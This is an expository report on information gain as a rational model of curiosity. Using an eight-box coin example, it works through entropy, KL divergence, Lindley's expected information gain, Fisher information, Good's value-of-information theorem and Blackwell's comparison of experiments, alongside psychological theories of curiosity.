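# Information gain as a rational account of curiosity

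## Curiosity, belief and uncertainty

Information gain is the amount by which an observation reduces uncertainty about some question. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed that scientists judge an experiment by the information gain they can expect from it. Psychologists later used information gain to explain which questions people ask and where they look, and computer scientists have used it to let programs choose their own data. On a rational account, curiosity is a sensible response to uncertainty, and information gain measures what the curious person or animal seeks.

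### A coin in one of eight boxes

Someone has put a coin in one of eight closed boxes, numbered 1 to 8, and an inquirer may ask yes-or-no questions about where it is. The eight possibilities ("it is in box 1" and so on) are the hypotheses, and together they form the hypothesis space. The probabilities the inquirer gives them before asking anything are the prior. An inquirer with no reason to favour any box gives each hypothesis a probability of 1/8. Asking a question is an experiment, which here means any action whose outcome bears on the unknown, such as taking a measurement, glancing under a lid or shaking a box. The probabilities the inquirer holds after learning the outcome are the posterior.

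Bayes' rule leads from prior to posterior. For a hypothesis *h* and an answer *a*,

P(*h* | *a*) = P(*h*) × P(*a* | *h*) / P(*a*)

where P(*a* | *h*) is the chance of getting that answer if the hypothesis is true, and P(*a*) is the chance of getting it at all. Suppose the inquirer asks whether the coin is in one of boxes 1 to 4, and hears "yes" from someone who always tells the truth. If the coin were in box 3, a "yes" would be certain; if it were in box 6, impossible. Overall the chance of a "yes" was 1/2. So box 3 goes from 1/8 to (1/8 × 1) / (1/2) = 1/4, and box 6 drops to zero.

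The rule also works with unreliable answers. If the person answering is wrong one time in four, a "yes" raises the probability of each of boxes 1 to 4 to only 3/16 and lowers that of each of boxes 5 to 8 to 1/16. The inquirer has learned something without ruling out any box, and we would like to know how much.

Entropy, which the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced as a measure of uncertainty, supplies the number:

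H = Σ P(*h*) × log₂(1/P(*h*))

The logarithm is 0 for a hypothesis that is certain, 1 for one with probability 1/2 and 3 for one with probability 1/8. Entropy, measured in bits, is the average of these values over all the hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities. For the eight boxes it is 8 × 1/8 × 3 = 3 bits, which is also the number of truthful answers the inquirer needs if every question cuts the remaining boxes in half. Entropy depends on the probabilities as well as the number of boxes. An inquirer who suspects box 1, giving it probability 1/2 and splitting the rest evenly among the other seven, starts at about 2.4 bits.

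The information gain of an answer is the entropy before it minus the entropy after it, which is how Coenen, Nelson and Gureckis (2018), in *Asking the right questions about the psychology of human inquiry*, define it in their review of the field. The truthful "yes" takes the inquirer from 3 bits to 2 and so gains 1 bit. The unreliable "yes" leaves 2.81 bits and gains only 0.19. (Lindley's measure, expected information gain, averages over all the answers that a question might get.)

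A fall in entropy misses one kind of learning. Take an inquirer who is 90% sure of box 1 and gives the other 10% to box 2, until a good witness speaks up and the two figures swap. The entropy is 0.47 bits before and 0.47 bits after, so by that measure the inquirer has gained nothing, despite having changed their mind almost completely. The KL divergence (after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler) measures the shift itself. For each hypothesis, one takes the logarithm of the ratio of posterior to prior, and then averages these logarithms using the posterior probabilities as weights:

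D(posterior ‖ prior) = Σ P(*h* | *a*) × log₂(P(*h* | *a*) / P(*h*))

The KL divergence is 2.54 bits for the swap and 1 bit for the truthful "yes" in the original case. The 1 bit equals the fall in entropy, and the two measures always agree when the prior is even. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the answer leaves the probabilities unchanged. The order of the two distributions matters, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. In the opposite direction, from posterior to prior, the divergence for the truthful "yes" is infinite, because the prior gave some probability to boxes that the posterior rules out.

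### What psychologists have meant by curiosity

This report has not yet discussed the desire to know where the coin is. That desire is a subject for psychology, where the word "curiosity" has never had a settled meaning. Kidd and Hayden (2015), in *The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity*, say the lack of an agreed definition is one of the things that have held back research. They start from William James, who in 1899 called curiosity "the impulse towards better cognition", and among later writers they give the most weight to Daniel Berlyne.

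Berlyne, who studied curiosity from 1950 into the 1970s, classified it along two dimensions. The first separates perceptual from epistemic curiosity. Perceptual curiosity is a drive towards new or ambiguous sights, sounds and smells, and it fades with exposure. Berlyne found it in both animals and people. Epistemic curiosity is a drive to acquire knowledge, which he thought was mainly or only human. The second dimension separates specific exploration, the search for one missing piece of information, from diversive exploration, the search for almost any stimulation when bored. Kidd and Hayden illustrate specific exploration with monkeys that work at mechanical puzzles without a food reward, and diversive exploration with rats that, when they have no task, prefer the unfamiliar parts of a maze.

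Researchers disagree about whether diversive exploration counts as curiosity. Kidd and Hayden treat it as one of Berlyne's kinds of curiosity. McNary (2024) argues from Berlyne's 1960 and 1966 writings that he used the word only for specific exploration and regarded diversive exploration as separate. McNary attributes much of the difficulty in measuring curiosity to this confusion. Of ten questionnaires checked against Berlyne's theory, nine did not fit it and one fit partly. The distinction matters because information gain fits specific exploration much more easily. If someone wants to know which box holds a coin, one can compute the entropy over their hypotheses. But a person who opens boxes out of boredom to see what turns up may have no list of possibilities in mind, and then it is unclear what the entropy would be computed over.

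Berlyne also proposed that novelty, complexity, surprise and ambiguity trigger curiosity. He called them collative variables, because a person or animal can detect them only by comparing one thing with another. A stimulus is surprising relative to what one expected, or, in terms of the boxes, relative to a prior. On his theory, pleasure follows an inverted U, highest for moderate stimulation and lower when there is too little or too much.

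George Loewenstein's theory comes closest to the language of entropy. Loewenstein (1994), in *The psychology of curiosity*, described curiosity as "a form of cognitively induced deprivation" that arises when someone perceives a gap between what they know and what they want to know. Marvin and Shohamy (2016) trace the idea through Berlyne to James, who wrote of a gap in knowledge in 1890, and credit Loewenstein with treating more concretely what information is worth to the person seeking it. Loewenstein likened curiosity to hunger. It is intense, makes people impulsive, and passes once they have the answer, which tends to disappoint.

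Loewenstein's information gap differs from entropy, which falls from 3 bits at the start to zero when the inquirer finds the coin. A gap has to be noticed and has to concern something the person wants to know, whereas the boxes hold 3 bits of uncertainty whether or not anybody cares about the coin. As McNary summarises the theory, curiosity grows as the gap narrows, so an inquirer who is down to two boxes should be more curious than one who still faces eight. Yet the first has only 1 bit left to learn and the second has 3. Counting only the gain from the next question would predict level curiosity, because the best yes-or-no question gains exactly 1 bit in either position. Experiments can therefore distinguish the hypothesis that curiosity tracks the information gap from the hypothesis that it tracks information gain.

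Newer theories also disagree about which quantity curiosity tracks. Liquin (2026), in *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity*, lists expected learning, learning progress (the rate at which one's predictions improve) and the information gap as candidates, and notes a further dispute over whether any one of them is enough. Her own experiments, with 419 participants in all, indicate that feeling curious differs from seeking information, so a theory that predicts one may fail to predict the other. In the first, 82 students rated their curiosity about trivia questions, knowing that they would have to press a key either 15 or 60 times to see each answer. The average rating was 3.53 out of 7 for answers that took 15 presses and 3.56 for those that took 60. When later participants could decline the work, however, the effort did affect which answers they sought.

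Golman and Loewenstein point out that in standard economic theory, people seek information only so far as it helps them make better decisions. In everyday speech, curiosity means nearly the opposite, a wish to know for its own sake. An observer often cannot tell which motive is at work. Kidd and Hayden describe a monkey that performs a colour task in return for a look at its surroundings. The monkey may simply want to look, or it may expect the view to be useful. They define curiosity loosely, as a drive state for information, and leave the motive open.

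### What a rational account claims

The word "rational" here refers to rational analysis, a method the psychologist John R. Anderson proposed in *The Adaptive Character of Thought* (1990). He wanted to explain human cognition by looking at "what is outside the human head" and working out what behaviour would be best, given the structure of the environment and the person's goals. He chose this approach partly because he thought that experiments on behaviour alone would never show which mechanism the mind contains, since infinitely many mechanisms can produce the same behaviour.

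The method has six steps, which the boxes can illustrate. The researcher specifies the goal (to find the coin in as few questions as possible), models the environment (the coin is equally likely to be in any box), and makes minimal assumptions about the person's limitations (they can ask only one yes-or-no question at a time). The researcher then derives the best behaviour, which is to halve the remaining boxes with each question and find the coin in three. Naming the boxes one by one takes 4.375 questions on average. The last two steps are to compare the prediction with what people do and, if it fails, to revise the assumptions and start again.

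The fourth step does not require people to do any such derivation. Chater and Oaksford (2000), in *The Rational Analysis of Mind and Behavior*, borrow the vision scientist David Marr's analogy that aerodynamics explains why birds can fly, though birds know no aerodynamics. A child who halves the boxes because her older sister taught her the trick fits the analysis as well as one who computes entropies. For the same reason, the analysis can hold even though the calculations are often too hard for any brain. The optimal solution explains why a rule of thumb works, but finding that rule is a separate task.

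Chater and Oaksford also propose a goal for curious behaviour. Children, animals and scientists often seem to investigate things with no particular use in view. Chater and Oaksford suggest that the right standard for such disinterested inquiry may be information theory rather than decision theory, which is the mathematics of choosing acts by their payoffs. This brings information gain into the account, but it is also the weakest point in the argument, because it builds the desire for information into the problem. Given that goal, it is unsurprising that the best behaviour is to gather information efficiently. An economist and a cognitive psychologist who reviewed *The Adaptive Character of Thought* made a more general version of this complaint when they observed that a person's goals are probably as much inside the head as outside it.

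The same reviewers found that much of the book's predictive success came from auxiliary assumptions. In Anderson's theory of memory, for instance, each memory has some probability of being needed, and the mind should stop searching once that probability falls below the cost of retrieving the memory divided by the gain from having it. But to get forgetting curves of the right shape, he had to tune a model of how often needs recur. Other critics have called such models just-so stories, in which the theorist makes up an environment to suit the data. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Rational analysis* gives the best available reply for memory, which is that researchers counted how words recur in *New York Times* headlines and found a pattern much like the one Anderson's model assumed. An account of curiosity needs similar evidence. One can nearly always find a prior under which people's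 odd questions were excellent, but this explains little without independent evidence that people hold that prior.

Chater and Oaksford (1999), in *Ten years of the rational analysis of cognition*, concede that a problem can have several good solutions that look nothing like the best one. For example, two routes through the same cities may be almost equally short but share hardly any roads. People could therefore be doing well even if their behaviour differs greatly from the predicted optimum.

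### Should, do, and works

Information gain has been used to support three claims, which are easily confused because they share a formula. The first is the normative claim that a rational agent ought to seek information. Statisticians such as Lindley had this in mind when they worked out how a scientist should choose among experiments, and the evidence for it comes from arguments and proofs. The second is the descriptive claim that people do seek information in roughly this way, which only experiments on people can settle. Coenen and colleagues review studies ranging from eye movements to the game of Twenty Questions, and they credit the claim with many successes but judge it still lacking as a theory of human inquiry. The third is the engineering claim that a machine that seeks information learns well. A common example is a program that picks which document a human should label next, so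 as to need fewer labels, and the test is whether it learns faster than programs that do not choose.

Support for one of these claims is weak support for the others. People might fall well short of a standard that is nonetheless correct. They might also meet it in a laboratory task where it is the wrong standard, because the experimenter pays for correct guesses rather than for information. And a robot that learns quickly when rewarded for information shows that the method works for that robot in the places where its builders tried it. It doesn't show whether a curious child does anything similar.

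## Lindley's measure of what an experiment is expected to reveal

An inquirer has to choose a question before hearing the answer, and the amount of information gained may depend on that answer. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, therefore averaged the gain over all possible answers, weighting each by its probability.

### From telephone lines to experiments

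In 1948 Shannon published a theory of communication over noisy channels, such as telephone lines. A sender picks a message, noise garbles it, and the receiver tries to work out the message from the garbled signal. Shannon measured the information transmitted as the average reduction in the receiver's entropy about the message. *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer, 2010) describes how Lindley applied this measure to statistics. The true hypothesis takes the place of the message, the experiment takes the place of the line, and the data take the place of the signal. An engineer with a fixed line can choose how often to send each message to transmit the most information, whereas a scientist can choose the experiment but not the probabilities of the hypotheses, which the prior fixes.

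The textbook section *Reference posterior distributions* traces Lindley's measure back to a 1950 book by the statistician I. J. Good, which used the logarithm of a likelihood ratio as the information an observation provides for favouring one hypothesis over another. For example, suppose a witness who is right 90% of the time says "yes" when asked whether the coin is in boxes 1 to 4. A "yes" is nine times as probable if the coin is there as if it is not, and the base-2 logarithm of 9 is 3.17 bits. In 1951, Kullback and Leibler averaged such logarithms over the data, which gives 2.54 bits for this witness. But there is only 1 bit of uncertainty about which half holds the coin. The 2.54 bits measure how easily data would separate two given hypotheses. How much an inquirer will learn also depends on what the inquirer already believes, so Lindley's measure includes the prior.

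Lindley's aim was also unusual for the time. Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024), in *Optimal experimental design*, recount that Ronald Fisher and his collaborators, working on agricultural trials, designed experiments to make a hypothesis test as sensitive as possible. Decision theorists such as Abraham Wald judged an experiment by the losses from acting on its results. In that tradition, David Blackwell ranked one experiment above another if it served at least as well in every decision problem, so many pairs could not be ranked. Lindley was interested in problems where the object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". The astronomer Loredo (2004), in *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration*, says this describes the physical sciences well, since researchers there mostly report what the data imply for various hypotheses and have no formal decision to make.

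Given a prior, Lindley's measure assigns every experiment a number, so any two can be compared. Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, objects that information about an unknown has many aspects and that no single number could capture them all. He accepts that a complete ranking requires a single number, and that the choice of measure should depend on which aspect the experimenter cares about.

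### One quantity, three formulas

Lindley's measure is the expected information gain (EIG). In terms of entropy, it is the uncertainty before the experiment minus the average uncertainty after it:

EIG = H(prior) − Σ P(*a*) × H(posterior after *a*)

where the sum runs over the possible answers *a*. An inquirer who asks a truthful witness "is it in box 1?" has one chance in eight of hearing "yes", which would settle the matter and gain all 3 bits. Otherwise seven boxes remain and the entropy falls only to 2.81 bits, a gain of 0.193. The average is 1/8 × 3 + 7/8 × 0.193 = 0.544 bits. "Is it in the first four?" gains exactly 1 bit whatever the answer, so it is the better question, although it can never end the search at once.

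One can also average the KL divergence, the shift in belief that each answer would produce:

EIG = Σ P(*a*) × D(posterior after *a* ‖ prior)

The third formula starts from the answers instead of the hypotheses:

EIG = H(answer) − Σ P(*h*) × H(answer if *h* is true)

H(answer) is the inquirer's uncertainty about what the witness will say. The subtracted term is the uncertainty about the answer that would remain even if the inquirer knew where the coin was. This remainder is noise, or irreducible uncertainty, because learning more about the boxes cannot remove it.

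The three formulas agree because of Bayes' rule, which can be rearranged as

P(*h* | *a*) / P(*h*) = P(*a* | *h*) / P(*a*)

Averaging the logarithm of the left-hand side over every combination of hypothesis and answer gives both the expected fall in entropy and the expected KL divergence. Averaging the logarithm of the right-hand side gives the entropy of the answer minus the noise. The two averages are equal, and information theorists call their value the mutual information between answer and hypothesis. It is symmetrical, so learning the answer reduces uncertainty about the box, on average, by as much as learning the box would reduce uncertainty about the answer. Ebrahimi and colleagues point out that the agreement between the expected fall in entropy and the expected divergence is peculiar to Shannon's measures. It generally fails for later variants such as Rényi's.

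The third formula is often the quickest to use. For a witness who is right 90% of the time, the noise is the entropy of a 90/10 split, 0.469 bits, whatever the question. If the inquirer asks about box 1, the chance of a "yes" is 1/8 × 0.9 + 7/8 × 0.1 = 0.2, so the entropy of the answer is 0.722 bits.

| Experiment | Entropy of the outcome (bits) | Noise (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) |
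|---|---|---|---|
| "In the first four?", truthful witness | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "In box 1?", truthful witness | 0.544 | 0 | 0.544 |
| "In the first four?", witness right 90% of the time | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| "In box 1?", witness right 90% of the time | 0.722 | 0.469 | 0.253 |
| Tossing a fair coin | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When one answer in ten is wrong, the halving question loses almost half its value and the question about box 1 loses more than half. Even after a "yes" about box 1, the probability that the coin is there is only 0.1125/0.2, or 56%.

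The coin toss in the last row has an outcome as unpredictable as the best question's, but it provides no information about the boxes because its result is unrelated to them. When the noise is the same for every experiment, one can ignore it and pick the experiment whose outcome is hardest to predict. Statisticians call this maximum entropy sampling, and Loredo recommends it when the noise does not depend on the signal, because it saves much calculation. If the experiments differ in noise, this shortcut can lead an inquirer to prefer the coin toss to the question about box 1.

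Relabelling the hypotheses does not change the measure, whether that means renumbering the boxes or recording a length in inches or as a logarithm. The measure does depend on which unknown one wants to learn about. Huan and colleagues give the example of a substance that leaks from an unknown point in a square region, spreads out and drifts towards the top right. An experimenter can place one sensor. The best place to put it for finding the leak is roughly a fifth of the square's width from the centre. The best place for predicting how much of the substance will later reach a particular spot is markedly different, and depends on the spot. Ebrahimi and colleagues prove a related result for observations that are independent once one knows the hypothesis: a sample cannot carry more information about the next observation than about the hypothesis, and in common statistical models it carries much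 less.

### Repeated questions and unwelcome answers

Suppose the 90% witness has said that the coin is in the first four boxes. The inquirer now assigns a probability of 0.9 to that half and wonders whether to ask the same question again. If the witness's mistakes are independent, the chance of another "yes" is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The inquirer's uncertainty about which half holds the coin is now 0.469 bits, and the table shows how each answer would change it.

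| Second answer | Probability | New belief in the two halves | Fall in entropy (bits) | KL divergence from prior to posterior (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.82 | 0.988 / 0.012 | 0.374 | 0.096 |
| "No" | 0.18 | 0.5 / 0.5 | −0.531 | 0.737 |
| Average | | | 0.211 | 0.211 |

A "no" takes the inquirer from 0.9/0.1 back to even odds, which raises the entropy by 0.531 bits, so by that measure the inquirer has lost information. The KL divergence is positive for both answers, and it is almost eight times as large for the "no", which changes the inquirer's mind, as for the "yes", which confirms what they already thought. The two measures rank the answers in opposite orders but have the same average. Whether a person finds the "no" more interesting or merely annoying is a psychological question, and the formula for the average has no bearing on it.

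The average can never be negative. Each KL divergence is zero or more, so their average is too, and it is zero only if the answer is independent of the hypothesis, as with the coin toss. This guarantee holds by the inquirer's own lights. Someone who is 90% sure of the first half expects to gain 0.211 bits by asking again. If the coin is in fact in the second half, the witness will say "no" nine times out of ten, and the average result is a loss of 0.44 bits. (For this inquirer, of course, losing confidence is an improvement.)

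Gains also add up over a sequence of questions. The first question gains 0.531 bits and the repeat gains 0.211 on average, for a total of 0.742, the same as if the inquirer had asked both questions at once and received the answers together. The second gain must be calculated given the first answer. Huan and Marzouk (2011), in *Simulation-based optimal Bayesian experimental design for nonlinear systems*, warn that the gains of two experiments, calculated separately, do not generally sum to the gain of the pair. So doing the best single experiment twice is often a poor plan. Instead of repeating the question, the inquirer could ask whether the coin is in box 1, 2, 5 or 6. The current probabilities of those boxes add up to one half, so this question gains another 0.531 bits, for a total of 1.062.

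Each repeat gains less than the last because earlier answers leave less uncertainty to remove. This decline depends on the answers being independent given the hypothesis, and gains can increase if they are not. Suppose a witness either always lies or always tells the truth, with even odds. Asking this witness whether the coin is in the first four boxes gains nothing about the coin, since a "yes" is equally likely wherever it is. Asking whether Paris is in France also gains nothing about the coin. Together the two answers gain 1 bit, because the reply about Paris shows whether to believe the reply about the boxes. The inquirer must therefore keep track of the witness's honesty as well as the coin's location. In *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) make the general point that the gains of the separate steps sum to the total only if one updates beliefs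 about everything in the model, including the parts one has no interest in.

### Lines, doses and Fisher information

Before Lindley, and long after, most work on the design of experiments used Fisher information, which Ronald Fisher introduced in 1922. It measures how sharply the probability of the data changes when the unknown changes slightly. If a small change in the unknown would make the observed data much less probable, the data allow a precise estimate of the unknown. With several unknowns, Fisher information is a matrix, a square table of numbers with a row and a column for each unknown.

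Stone (1959), in *Application of a Measure of Information to the Design and Comparison*, of regression experiments, connected this tradition with Lindley's. In linear regression the experimenter assumes that each measurement is a weighted sum of the unknowns plus some noise, here Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve. The inverse of the Fisher matrix then gives the variances of the usual estimates, and Stone saw a strong argument for simply reporting it, because it depends neither on the unknowns nor on the data. But many experimenters, he wrote, want a single number. Gustav Elfving had used the trace of the inverse matrix, which adds up the variances of the estimates. Stone used Lindley's measure, and it comes out as

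EIG = ½ log₂ (det(*F* + *R*) / det *R*)

*F* is the Fisher matrix of the planned measurements, *R* is the inverse of the prior's covariance matrix, and "det" is the determinant. A large det(*F* + *R*) means that after the experiment the unknowns will probably lie within a small region. *R* is the same for every experiment, so the best experiment has the largest det(*F* + *R*). Chaloner and Verdinelli (1995), in *Bayesian Experimental Design*, call this criterion Bayes D-optimality, where D stands for determinant. The older criterion, plain D-optimality, leaves out the prior and maximises det *F*.

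Suppose an experimenter wants to learn the height and slope of a straight line. They can measure its height anywhere from −1 to 1, with a noise variance of 1, and they start with independent Gaussian priors on the slope and on the height at zero, each with a variance of 1. A single measurement at zero gains 0.5 bits, all of it about the height, while a measurement at either end gains 0.79 bits. Two measurements at the same end gain 1.16 bits, but one at each end gains 1.58, so repeating a measurement is less informative here, as it was with repeated questions. Plain D-optimality also favors one measurement at each end, but it cannot rank single measurements, because one point cannot determine a line and det *F* is therefore zero wherever the point is. Stone's paper extended Lindley's treatment to singular cases like this one, where the data cannot determine all the parameters without the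 prior.

D-optimality has a practical advantage over Elfving's trace. Changing the units of the slope from metres to centimetres changes the sum of the variances, so a different design may be best by the trace, but the best design by the determinant stays the same. Stone also derived the form that Lindley's measure takes as the number of measurements grows, and showed that this form also follows from Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson's theory of hypothesis testing, which does not use priors. Statisticians who disagree about priors can therefore agree on the design of a large regression experiment.

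In these linear problems, the measured values shift the centre of the posterior but do not affect its width, so the fall in entropy is the same whatever those values are. An experimenter therefore gains nothing by waiting for the first result before choosing the second measurement, and Loredo notes that this limits how much optimal design can improve on ordinary practice.

In most other problems, Fisher information varies with the unknown. Chaloner and Verdinelli describe a laboratory at the University of Minnesota that tested batches of a drug on mice to find the dose that kills half of them. The laboratory ran 54 similar experiments on one drug, usually with six equally spaced doses and ten mice at each. Suppose the chance of death, *p*, rises with the dose along the S-shaped logistic curve. The Fisher information that one mouse provides about the half-lethal dose is then proportional to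 *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.25 at the half-lethal dose and only 0.01 at a dose that kills 99%, because almost any batch would kill a mouse at that dose. So the most informative dose is the one the experiment is meant to find.

Designers have tried several solutions. They can plug in a best guess, but the design may then depend heavily on that guess, and Rainforth and colleagues call it contradictory to rely on an estimate of the quantity one wants to learn. They can design for the worst case, which Huan and colleagues say generally leads to a hard optimisation problem. Or they can average over the values that the unknown might have, which means adopting a prior. For the mice, Chaloner and Verdinelli suggest basing the prior on the 54 earlier estimates, which show how much the half-lethal dose varies from batch to batch. Lindley's measure already averages over a prior, and it includes Fisher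 information as a limiting case. Ebrahimi and colleagues report that when the inquirer is deciding between two values that are very close together, the expected gain is approximately proportional to the Fisher information and to the square of the distance between the values.

Lindley thought that a theory of the information in an experiment would seem to need Bayesian ideas, but Finch (1964), in *The theory of Information and statistical inference. I*, set out to build one that never assigns probabilities to hypotheses. Rainforth and colleagues favour Lindley's approach but acknowledge that its calculation concerns data nobody has collected yet, so it can be only as good as the model that predicts them. They add that a rule of thumb may work better where no accurate model is available. Scientists were slow to adopt the theory. Nearly forty years after Lindley's paper, Chaloner and Verdinelli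 knew of only one publication with true case studies in which scientists had formally applied Bayesian ideas to an experiment before running it.

### When to stop

Lindley also used entropy in a stopping rule, under which the experimenter keeps taking observations until the entropy of the posterior falls to a level chosen in advance. Morris DeGroot later studied the same rule with other measures of uncertainty. In the example of the 90% witness, suppose the inquirer wants to know only which half holds the coin and stops once the entropy is at most 0.1 bits. Each "yes" cancels a "no", so only the difference between the number of "yes" and "no" answers matters. A difference of one leaves 0.469 bits and a difference of two leaves 0.095, so the inquirer stops when the difference reaches two. This takes two questions in 82% of cases and 2.44 on average. The half favoured at that point is the right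 one with probability 0.988.

The number of questions thus depends on the answers. Someone who fixed the number beforehand would ask too many when the witness is consistent and too few when the witness wavers. The rule also needs no payoffs, so it suits someone who has no decision to make. But the measure does not determine what the level should be. Someone who stands to win the coin can weigh another question against the better chance of opening the right box, but someone who is merely curious has to choose 0.1 bits, or 0.01, on some other ground.

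## Why a rational agent would seek information

The value of information is how much an experiment raises the expected payoff of a later decision, such as which box to open to win a coin. The best-known argument for seeking information is based on such payoffs and does not use entropy.

### Good's theorem

*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer posed in 1957. A gambler is thinking of betting on a horse called Eclipse. Eclipse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride, and a different one given that and much else about the race. On the view Ayer was attacking, probability is a logical relation between a hypothesis and some evidence, so both figures are correct. Ayer asked why the gambler should then prefer the figure based on more evidence.

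I. J. Good replied in 1967, in a three-page note, that more evidence leads to better bets. Take an agent who has to choose an act *d*, with a payoff U(*d*, *h*) that also depends on which hypothesis *h* is true. Before choosing, the agent can make an observation for free. For each possible answer *a* and each act *d*, let

g(*a*, *d*) = Σ P(*h*) × P(*a* | *h*) × U(*d*, *h*)

where the sum runs over the hypotheses. This is the part of the act's expected payoff that comes from cases in which the answer is *a*, so adding it up over all the answers gives the whole. An agent who chooses at once must take one act for every answer, and can expect at most

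max over *d* of [Σ g(*a*, *d*)]

An agent who looks first can take the best act for each answer, and expects

Σ [max over *d* of g(*a*, *d*)]

where both sums now run over the answers. The sum of the maxima is at least as large as the maximum of the sum, because the best act for a given answer does at least as well there as any act fixed in advance. So free evidence never lowers the expected payoff. It also adds nothing if one act is best whatever the answer, which means that evidence that could change no decision has a value of zero.

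The theorem is about expected payoff, so true evidence can still leave an agent worse off. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, describes someone who thinks sun, wind and rain equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 units in any weather. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, or 7 on average, so this person stays in. If they can first find out whether it is raining, they will go out when it is not, and their expected payoff rises to 9.33. But if it is windy, they will go out and get 6, when without checking they would have stayed in and got 8.

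Good did not claim much originality for the theorem. The statistician Leonard Savage had proved a form of it in 1954, and Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that Frank Ramsey sketched one in two manuscript pages in the 1920s. Torsell adds Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician who published a closely related argument in 1931. In her example, a playing card lies face down, and the chance that it is a jack, queen or king is 3 in 13. Someone then notices a mark on its back and remembers that only a fifth of the marked cards are jacks, queens or kings, so the chance becomes 1 in 5. Both probabilities are right given what the person knows at the time, but Hosiasson showed that a gambler who bets on the fuller description can expect to win at least as much as one who ignores the mark.

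### When an agent should refuse free evidence

Skyrms identifies the assumptions behind the proof. The observation must not alter the thing the agent cares about. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry for later, but he uses it up by lighting it to check that it is dry. The agent must also expect to update by Bayes' rule and then to choose the best act. A prisoner has reason not to look if he believes that his captor is about to insert a worm into his brain that will make him conclude the opposite of whatever he observes. So does a compulsive loser, who learns correctly but then picks the worst act available.

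Pettigrew gives a subtler case, adapted from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. A dial has four positions in a circle, numbered 1 to 4, and its hand is equally likely to point to any of them. A quick glance narrows the hand down to its true position and the two neighbours. If it points to 1, the agent learns that it points to 4, 1 or 2, and so gives an even number a probability of 2/3, although the true number is odd. The same happens at every position, so the glance always makes the wrong answer to "odd or even?" seem more likely. Offered a bet on odd or even that costs 6 and pays 10, the agent would decline before glancing but would always bet on the wrong one afterwards. Good's proof fails here because it assumes a set of answers of which exactly one is true, while the possible pieces of evidence in this case overlap. The agent could avoid the mistake by reasoning that only a hand at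 1 would produce this impression, but philosophers dispute whether someone with such blurred sight can reason that way.

The theorem also depends on which theory of choice is assumed. Good used Savage's, in which choosing an act has no bearing on which hypothesis is true. Evidential decision theorists judge an act by what they would expect to happen if they learned they had chosen it. Skyrms tests their view on a version of Newcomb's problem. An experimenter has put a million dollars in an opaque box if her test predicted that the subject would take only that box, and has left it empty if she predicted that the subject would also take a transparent box containing $1,000. She now offers a free peek inside the opaque box. An evidential decision theorist will presumably refuse, expecting to take both boxes whatever the peek reveals, because taking both would be a sign that the opaque box is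 empty.

Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes the Bayesian lore that apparent exceptions like these involve a hidden cost of learning. The dial is a counterexample, because the glance costs nothing and the loss comes from how the agent interprets the reading. None of these complications arises when an inquirer questions a witness with a known error rate, so Good's theorem holds.

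### One guess at eight boxes

Good's theorem only gives an agent a reason not to refuse evidence. To choose between two questions, the agent has to compare their values, and the more informative question may not be the more valuable one.

Suppose the inquirer may ask a truthful witness one question and then open one of the eight boxes. Without a question, the chance of finding the coin is 1/8. After "is it in the first four?", four boxes remain and the chance is 1/4. After "is it in box 1?", there is a 1/8 chance of a "yes", which guarantees success, and a 7/8 chance of a "no", which leaves a 1/7 chance of success, so the overall chance is 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4. The two questions are equally valuable, although the first gains 1 bit of information and the second 0.544. Any other yes-or-no question about the boxes would do as well, provided both answers are possible. An answer that leaves *n* boxes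 has a probability of *n*/8 and gives a 1/*n* chance of a correct guess, so each possible answer contributes 1/8 to the chance of success.

A question that provides more information can be less useful for winning a prize. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be in any of eight boxes, and the inquirer wins by saying correctly whether it is in box 1. Saying "no" without asking anything wins 7 times in 8. Asking whether the coin is in boxes 1 to 4 provides 1 bit of information, but "no" is still the better reply whatever the answer, so the question is worth nothing. Asking whether the coin is in box 1 provides only 0.544 bits on average, but it makes the win certain and is therefore worth an eighth of the prize.

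In *Utility, informativity and protocols*, van Rooy, who studies how people use questions in conversation, defines the value of a question as the average value of its answers. An answer's value can be defined either as the improvement it brings over the act already planned or as the change in what the inquirer expects to win. The inquirer who suspects box 1 gives it a probability of 1/2 and each of the others 1/14. If they hear that the coin is in the first four boxes, the probability of box 1 rises to 0.7. This answer is worth nothing on the first definition, because the inquirer was going to open box 1 anyway, and 0.2 on the second. A "no" is worth 0.25 on the first definition, because the inquirer avoids an empty box, and −0.25 on the second, because their prospects are now worse. Averaged over both answers, each definition gives 1/14, and van Rooy proves that the averages always agree.

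### Garbled copies

Because value depends on the prize, either of two questions may be the better one for some purpose. In papers of 1951 and 1953, Blackwell worked out when one experiment is at least as good as another for every purpose. Suppose someone takes a truthful witness's answers and reverses each with a probability of one in ten. The result is indistinguishable from the testimony of a witness who is right 90% of the time. Reversing 3 in 16 of the 90% witness's answers gives, in turn, the testimony of one who is right 75% of the time. In both cases the less reliable testimony is a garbled copy of the more reliable, meaning that a person could manufacture it without knowing where the coin is. (Blackwell's term is that the better experiment is sufficient for the other.)

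Blackwell's theorem is that one experiment does at least as well as another in every decision problem if and only if the other is a garbled copy of it. The "if" direction is easy to prove, because someone with the clear answer can garble it and then do whatever the holder of the garbled answer would have done. It is harder to prove the converse, that an experiment which never does worse than another can be garbled to reproduce it. When answers are truthful, "which box is it in?" is at least as useful as "which half is it in?" for every purpose, because any answer to the first question also answers the second.

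Ginebra gives an equivalent condition in terms of beliefs. The better experiment yields more widely spread posteriors, so the average of any convex function of the posterior is at least as large as under the other experiment. A convex function has a graph that never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. Negative entropy is convex, so expected information gain never ranks a garbled copy of an experiment above the original.

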